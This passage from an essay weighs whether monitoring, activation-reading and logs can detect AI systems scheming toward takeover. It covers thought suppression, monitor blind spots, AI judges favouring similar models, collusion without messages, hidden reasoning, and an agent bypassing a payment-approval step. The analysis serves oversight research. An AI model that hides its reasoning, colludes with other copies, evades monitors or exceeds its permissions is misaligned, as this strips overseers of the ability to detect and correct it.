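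Even a good reading is only a list of words, without the relations between them. Suppose the agent's readings had contained "invoice", "limit" and "approve". The agent might have been raising the limit to get the invoice through without approval, or checking that the invoice would still need approval under the new limit. An investigator would have to work out which from the rest of the evidence.

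### How training changes the readings

Karnofsky thought mind-reading could stop working if developers shut down or retrain every AI that looks dangerous inside, because they might end up selecting for AIs that only look safe inside. He thought it would be a good deal harder for a dangerous AI to look safe inside than to behave deceptively.

Models have some control over what the lens shows. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, it copied the sentence perfectly, and "orange" was at the top of the readings. Larger models were generally better at holding an idea like this. Keeping an idea out was harder. An idea appeared less often when a model was told to ignore it than when the model was told to think about it, but more often than when it was never mentioned.

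A model's failed attempts to suppress a thought may leave traces in its activations. Researchers told a model not to think about 40 different things, and the forbidden idea appeared in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials, and "damn" in 82%. In the same model before its training as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. The researchers caution that these words might come from the instruction itself and not from the failure. If they do come from the failure, they could support Shulman's view that a deceiver with a false story to maintain will give something away.

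Training has a stronger influence than instructions. In one experiment, researchers took 10,000 partly finished tasks, interrupted each with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer with a thoughtful reflection, but not to finish the tasks. They then tested it, without interruptions, on 27 cases in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. On a scale where 1 is fully dishonest, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more common in the readings. When the researchers removed 176 directions of this kind, the score rose to 0.22.

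Here the readings and the behaviour improved together, and the removal showed that they were connected. But the developers changed the lens's readings by training only on written text, so ordinary training could also change them unintentionally, possibly for the worse, just as it can change the chain of thought. Shulman's proposed test, training an AI to beat the detector, would show more directly how long the readings can be trusted.

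### Whether a warning is any use without a cure

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It*, doubt that reading a model's thoughts would help much even if it worked. In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, they say that engineers could respond to a detector's alarm by retraining the AI until the alarm stopped, but the AI might just learn to hide the thought from the detector. They think it is far easier to train an AI to do that than to change what it actually prefers.

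They also think the dangerous thought isn't a stray defect, because an AI whose preferences differ from its operators' would get more of what it wants by subverting them, and the abilities that let it notice useful opportunities elsewhere would let it notice that one. They compare this with models' tendency to make things up. Engineers can see that it happens, but nobody can remove the part of the network responsible.

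The experiment with Haiku weakens this argument a little, because the researchers made a model more honest and identified some of the directions responsible. But this falls far short of correcting an AI that has reasons to resist. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that detecting a problem doesn't fix it, and that retraining against the alarm is the worst response, since it may destroy the alarm.

But a developer can act on a warning without knowing how to fix the problem. Karnofsky replies that early warnings, or early evidence that there is no problem, would let people adjust how cautious they are. A developer could delay a release, take away an agent's access to the payment system or go back to an older model. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped all use of its research model without having to repair it first.

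Yudkowsky and Soares accept that reading an AI's thoughts would be "helpful", but say "it's not a solution". They doubt that everyone would stop when the alarm went off. This doubt is more about companies than about the detector, and OpenAI's decision to let its test continue after the 27 June alert gives it some support.

### Reading human brains

Nobody can examine an employee's brain in anything like this detail. Byrnes points out that even a mouse has far too many neurons for researchers to measure and manipulate all of them as it thinks. Functional MRI, the usual brain scan for such work, measures changes in blood flow instead of recording neurons directly. Those changes lag behind the neurons' activity by several seconds and combine the effects of a great many cells.

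Brain scans can still reveal some of what a person is hearing or thinking. In 2023, Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin used them to reconstruct the gist of stories that volunteers heard or silently told themselves. The researchers first had to train a decoder for each volunteer, using 16 hours of that person's scans. Each decoder worked poorly on anyone else, and volunteers could defeat it by counting or thinking of a different story.

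Electrodes inside the brain give a much clearer signal. In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford and other universities used such implants to decode sentences that four people with severe paralysis only imagined saying. Accuracy reached 74% with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The electrodes were in an area that controls movement, including speech, so they could pick up imagined words, but they were not meant to detect motives.

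An AI developer needs neither surgery nor the model's cooperation to read its activations, and one lens works on every copy of the model. The developer can also check a reading by changing it. When Sonnet 4.5 silently chose a sport, the lens showed "soccer". The researchers replaced it with "rugby", and the model said it had been thinking of rugby. Across 14 categories, swaps like this put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. Kunz's team could compare a decoded sentence with the one a volunteer had agreed to imagine, but they couldn't replace it with a different sentence. To keep users' thoughts private, they also tested a decoder that does nothing until the user imagines a password.

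## Whether being watchable offsets the advantages of digital minds

In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs of ordinary human ability win because there are hundreds of millions of them, working quickly and together. Each of these advantages leaves evidence that a monitor could find, though some leave more than others.

### Copying and the chance of getting caught

A plot that needs a thousand copies to act gives monitors a thousand chances to catch one. Suppose a monitor catches each attempt with probability p, independently of the others. As with random sampling of transcripts, the chance of at least one detection in n attempts is

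1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001, the monitor has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching any given attempt, but a 63% chance of catching at least one in 1,000 attempts.

Catching one AI copy misbehaving is also more useful than catching one person, because the developer can then search every other copy's stored transcripts for the same behaviour.

The doubtful part of the calculation is the word "independently". Copies share their weights, so they'll tend to misbehave in the same way, and one monitor usually reads them all. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the monitor is blind to the whole class of act, perhaps because it can't follow the mathematics of a flaw planted in an encryption program. The chance of a detection is then

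0.7 × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

which never exceeds 70%, however many copies take part. Human plotters differ more from one another. If each had a separate 30% chance of using a method that investigators can't see, the rest would still give the plot away in the end.

| Attempts | No blind spot | 30% chance of one shared blind spot | Separate 30% chance for each plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 44% | 50% |
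| 5,000 | 99% | 70% | 97% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 70% | 99.9% |

The 30% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure. A clean record doesn't help much in estimating it. If agents had made 5,000 attempts without triggering an alarm, the probability of a blind spot would rise from 30% to about 98%. But the developer doesn't know whether agents made any attempts, and honest agents would leave the same clean record. Planting fake attacks in the transcripts can reveal some blind spots, but only for acts that somebody thought to plant.

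### Speed

Speed is harder to offset. An agent working at 50 times a person's pace does 25 hours of human work in the half hour that OpenAI now allows its staff to rule out a false alarm. *On monitorability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2024) gives the example of flash crashes in financial markets, which are over before anyone can step in. It adds that when two agents run at very different speeds, the slower one can't usefully monitor the faster.

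That is a good reason not to rely on people for the first response. It matters less when the monitor is also software, because the monitor can run on the same kind of chips as the agent and stop a run without waiting for a person to respond. A developer can also make the agent wait before it takes actions that nobody can undo.

A takeover also includes steps that faster thinking wouldn't necessarily speed up. The Cold Takes post describes AIs setting up a "headquarters", meaning property where they can safely run servers, build factories and make weapons. Human allies would have to buy or rent the property, and builders would have to build on it. The AIs would have to avoid detection the whole time.

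Karnofsky replies that monitoring may reveal little. In his account, the AIs mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together, and the occasional incident doesn't stop the world from using AI. He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a civil war, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. Monitors would have the most time while the AIs prepare, but most transcripts from that period might contain only good work.

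### Coordination

When agents plot together, their operator can also keep the messages they send each other. If 700 agents each sent one message a day for 30 days, the operator would have 21,000 messages, and a monitor might need to understand only one of them to discover the plot.

Copies of an AI system may not need to send as many messages to coordinate. Two copies that would draw the same conclusion from the same news could act on the same day without any agreement, leaving a monitor no message to intercept. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) mentions functional decision theory, under which this would be rational because agents should cooperate when their decisions are correlated, even if neither can influence the other.

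But dividing the work of a conspiracy is harder than acting at the same moment. Some copies must acquire servers while others recruit humans, and identical copies with identical inputs would all choose the same task. To choose different ones, they need either messages or different instructions, and both leave a record. Without messages, each copy also has to think of the plan separately. If the copies write down their reasoning, the same thought will appear in thousands of transcripts.

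### Computers that nobody is watching

All of this assumes that the AI runs where its overseers can see it. Anyone who steals a model's weights or downloads an open-weight model can run it without keeping a log. The developer may still learn a good deal by studying its own copy, but it can't see what the other copies are doing.

An AI trying to escape from a monitored company has to start inside it, so the company's records should show some of its preparation. But the AI's transcripts would not record a theft of its weights by a human burglar or a foreign intelligence service, and an open release involves no theft.

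Copies outside the company start with fewer machines, which limits the damage for a while. Karnofsky's figure of hundreds of millions of copies assumes they run on the hardware that trained the model, which a thief doesn't get by stealing the weights. The copies would have to earn money and rent computers, and the firms renting them out could notice unusually heavy use even without reading the text. Karnofsky thinks the AIs could overcome this. Their headquarters would belong to people on paper, so the authorities might have trouble finding it, and a large population of AIs could fit into a small space underground.

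### Overseers who act on a warning

A warning helps only if the people who receive it change what they do. *If Anyone Builds It*'s companion page *But some AIs partly think in English* argues that AI companies mostly haven't. When a model lies or flatters, they train it some more and move on, as happened after Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, threatened reporters.

OpenAI stopped using its research model after the attack on Hugging Face, but it had never meant to sell that model. Switching off a model that millions of customers pay for would be much harder, and the evidence would probably be less clear than a break-in. A few suspicious words in the activations could have an innocent explanation, and a company that wanted to keep the model running would find one.

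*Testing for Scheming with Model Deletion* also argues that governments would probably be easier to persuade to ban a type of AI if there were unambiguous evidence that it would try to take over by force. But the tools for reading networks may improve too slowly to supply that evidence, and with imperfect tools it is hard to be extremely confident that a model isn't scheming (behaving well in order to pursue some other aim later). So the post recommends looking for tests that don't depend on reading the network.

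Overseers also have to be able to act on what they see. Karnofsky expects AIs to be at work throughout the economy, perhaps operating cars, robots and military drones, so switching them off would be disruptive even for a government willing to do it. Once the AIs had a headquarters, people might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many fairly small countries. An early warning, even an unclear one, is therefore much more useful than a clear one that comes late.

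### AI systems that watch AI systems

Since software does most of the monitoring, the argument also depends on AI monitors that work and don't side with the AIs they watch. Karnofsky thinks AIs plotting against people would be in an especially strong position if the AIs people turn to for help were part of the plot. Even a loyal monitor may have the same weaknesses as the agent it monitors.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges favor models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked other models' answers to exam questions without an answer key. The researchers measured similarity by how often two models gave the same answer, including the same wrong answer, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for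 those models' accuracy. One large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a bigger Llama model 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. These were older models marking exam papers, so the result may not carry over to spotting sabotage. If it does, adding a second monitor will do less to fix a blind spot. Suppose each of two monitors has a 30% chance of being blind to a type of act. If their blind spots are unrelated, both miss it 9% of the time, so adding the second monitor raises the maximum detection rate from 70% to 91%. If the second is blind in 80% of the cases where the first is, both miss it 24% of the time and the maximum is only 76%.

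A developer can do better by combining monitors that work differently, such as a language model, a probe on the activations and a fixed rule that blocks certain commands. A rule requiring a person's signature to raise any payment limit would have stopped the extra zero, regardless of the output of the agent or any other model.

### Predicting what an AI can do

The objections so far would apply to any large workforce of AIs. Yampolskiy argues for something stronger, that it is impossible to monitor advanced AI reliably. He defines monitorability as the ability to predict, for any input, which advanced capabilities a system might show:

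M(A): I → P(U)

Twenty advanced capabilities can be combined in more than a million ways. A model may have a skill that nobody notices until some input calls for it, and no developer can try every input. Yampolskiy says an AI doing the monitoring would face the same limits as a person.

He may be right about this, but predicting what an AI can do is different from seeing what it is doing. An employer who doesn't know that a clerk can pick locks can still catch him doing it on camera. The exceptions are capabilities that damage the record. If a model can plan without writing anything down, or hide messages well, its developer may find out only after the model has stopped relying on readable text.

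Inspecting the network also has limits. Yampolskiy cites a result by Goldwasser and colleagues that somebody who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor, a secret way to change its answers, that no efficient test can find even with full access to the code. That is a serious problem for anyone who buys a model from a stranger, but the log would still contain the input that triggered the backdoor and what the model did next.

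Yampolskiy himself suggests several partial remedies, including a complete log of an AI's thoughts and actions. If the AI's past states can be reproduced exactly, investigators could examine them months later with better tools. He quotes Turchin's remark that an AI can't start hiding its thoughts before it decides to hide them, so the decision itself should be visible. But training can reward silence about cheating until the model stops mentioning it, without the model ever deciding to hide anything.

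Yampolskiy's bleakest passages are about superintelligence, whose reasoning people might be unable to understand. If an AI is no smarter than the best humans, some expert can follow each step of its reasoning, given enough time. That expert may be hard to find, since only a few people could check a model as good as the best cryptographers. Yampolskiy also worries about trillions of agents, too many to monitor individually, but checking a sample helps when many copies share the same misconduct.

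However, an AI's reasoning can become harder to read even if the AI isn't superintelligent, as happened with GPT-6 Astra. *But some AIs partly think in English* describes another way this could happen. An AI might write that it will model its situation, score the options and take the one that rates highest. If that option involves deceiving people, the AI could choose it without ever writing "lie" or "cheat". A person of ordinary ability can reason like this too, for example in a cost-cutting memo.

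### Thoughts that an AI never has

In *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*, alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) describes a problem that overseers would face even if they could read an AI's mind perfectly. The Hawaii chaff flower died out because people were building things nearby, probably without thinking about the flower much at all. An AI might kill people in the same way, as a side effect of some huge project. Overseers would find no thought of killing anyone, so they would have to work out the consequences of a very complicated plan themselves.

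The payment agent could do something similar on a small scale. Suppose it removed the approval step because approvals slowed the script down, and never considered fraud. A monitor that searched its thoughts for signs of bad intent would find none, but one that compared the edit with the payments policy would still flag it.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied in the comments that people don't want an AI to seize power and will try to notice if it does. If they fail, he argued, the most likely explanation is that the AI was trying to stop them noticing, which requires thinking about what they'll notice. He accepted that a powerful enough AI could ignore people, as builders can ignore a colony of ants, but thought this much less likely to cause a disaster than deliberate deception. He also suggested asking the AI, every five minutes if necessary, whether people would be happy with the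 results of its plan, since a false answer to such an easy question would probably be deliberate.

Wentworth doubted that the answers would mean much, since nobody knows how to train an AI to answer such questions with what it really knows, and people wouldn't ask about effects they hadn't thought of. He also didn't think an AI would have to be far more intelligent than us to get its way. He imagined himself in a political dispute with a few dozen people of much lower intelligence. He would find the one or two officials who mattered and persuade them, while his opponents would at best organise a small protest that he could ignore.

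Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that an AI running on computers that people oversee can't ignore those people like this. The easiest plans, such as asking for more resources, would reveal that it was misaligned. It has to reject those plans, and the reason involves people noticing and switching it off. Training may have made the rejection automatic, so that the AI never thinks it through, but then overseers had a chance to spot the habit during training. Shah had more sympathy for Wentworth's view in the case of an AI loose on the internet, running on machines that nobody oversees.

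Shlegeris and Shah have the stronger argument in the case of Karnofsky's AIs. Wentworth's example depends on a wide gap in ability, and there is no such gap between these AIs and the most capable people watching them. The AIs also have to win a conflict, so they need servers that people can't switch off, which are hard to arrange without thinking about people.

Large numbers of AIs could still have some of the effects that Wentworth's argument attributes to intelligence. The people who wiped out the flower were no cleverer than other people, and a few hundred million AIs could change the world a great deal without plotting anything. But people, unlike the flower, would notice if a growing industry was poisoning their air. The evidence would be in the air rather than in any transcript, so the AIs' legibility would add little.

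### Minds that can read each other

Making AI systems easy to read may help AI conspirators as well as overseers. Conspirators need to trust one another, and an AI that could check what another AI was going to do would have an advantage that human plotters lack.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies this with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two agents have both broken the rules, and each would gain by reporting the other. Cooperating here means keeping quiet. Each cell gives the first agent's payoff, then the second's.

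| | Second keeps quiet | Second reports |
|---|---|---|
| First keeps quiet | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| First reports | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each agent does better by reporting, whatever the other does, so both report and get 0. The outcome can change if each agent is a program that reads the other's code before it acts. Such a program might cooperate only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program will both cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic, even though the reasoning seems circular because each copy's choice depends on a proof about the other's. Neither agent gains by switching to a program that reports, because the other would no longer find its proof and would report too.

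Real agents usually know less than this about one another, so Duclaux and colleagues varied how much each of eight small programs could learn about its opponent, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (exactly which program it is). In one setting, a program cooperated only if it assigned at least an 80% probability to facing a type it would cooperate with. At a transparency of 0.47, the only stable outcome was mutual betrayal. At 0.48, full cooperation became stable, and every simulated population reached it. Programs with a lower probability threshold needed less transparency, and those that required certainty needed full transparency. The sharp change between 0.47 and 0.48 depends partly on an assumption about an unsolved question concerning the length of proofs, but full cooperation also appeared at high transparency under the opposite assumption.

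These are toy programs, and language models can't read each other as easily. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received their opponents' code. Analysing that code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Language models have since become fairly good at this kind of analysis. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave them 239 short programs and asked whether each would keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 84% of the time, even after the researchers scrambled all the names in the code. But they point out that code can be inspected and tested in a way that a network's weights can't. An AI with another model's weights would need the same imperfect tools that human researchers use.

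Copies of the same model start with some knowledge of one another, because each can guess what the others would do by considering what it would do itself. The guess is less reliable when they have different instructions or have read different things. Developers can't remove this advantage, but they can decide what else agents learn about one another. For example, a company can show transcripts to its monitors without showing them to its agents.

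Hiding from the overseers can also make it harder for AIs to trust each other. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what they do without changing what the other sees, transparency no longer helps and the stable outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game. An AI that has learned to write innocent-looking reasoning whatever it intends can't use that reasoning to reassure an accomplice. It would need some other proof of good faith, such as a short program that both sides have checked and that carries out the deal. If that program ran on a monitored computer, the overseers could read it too.
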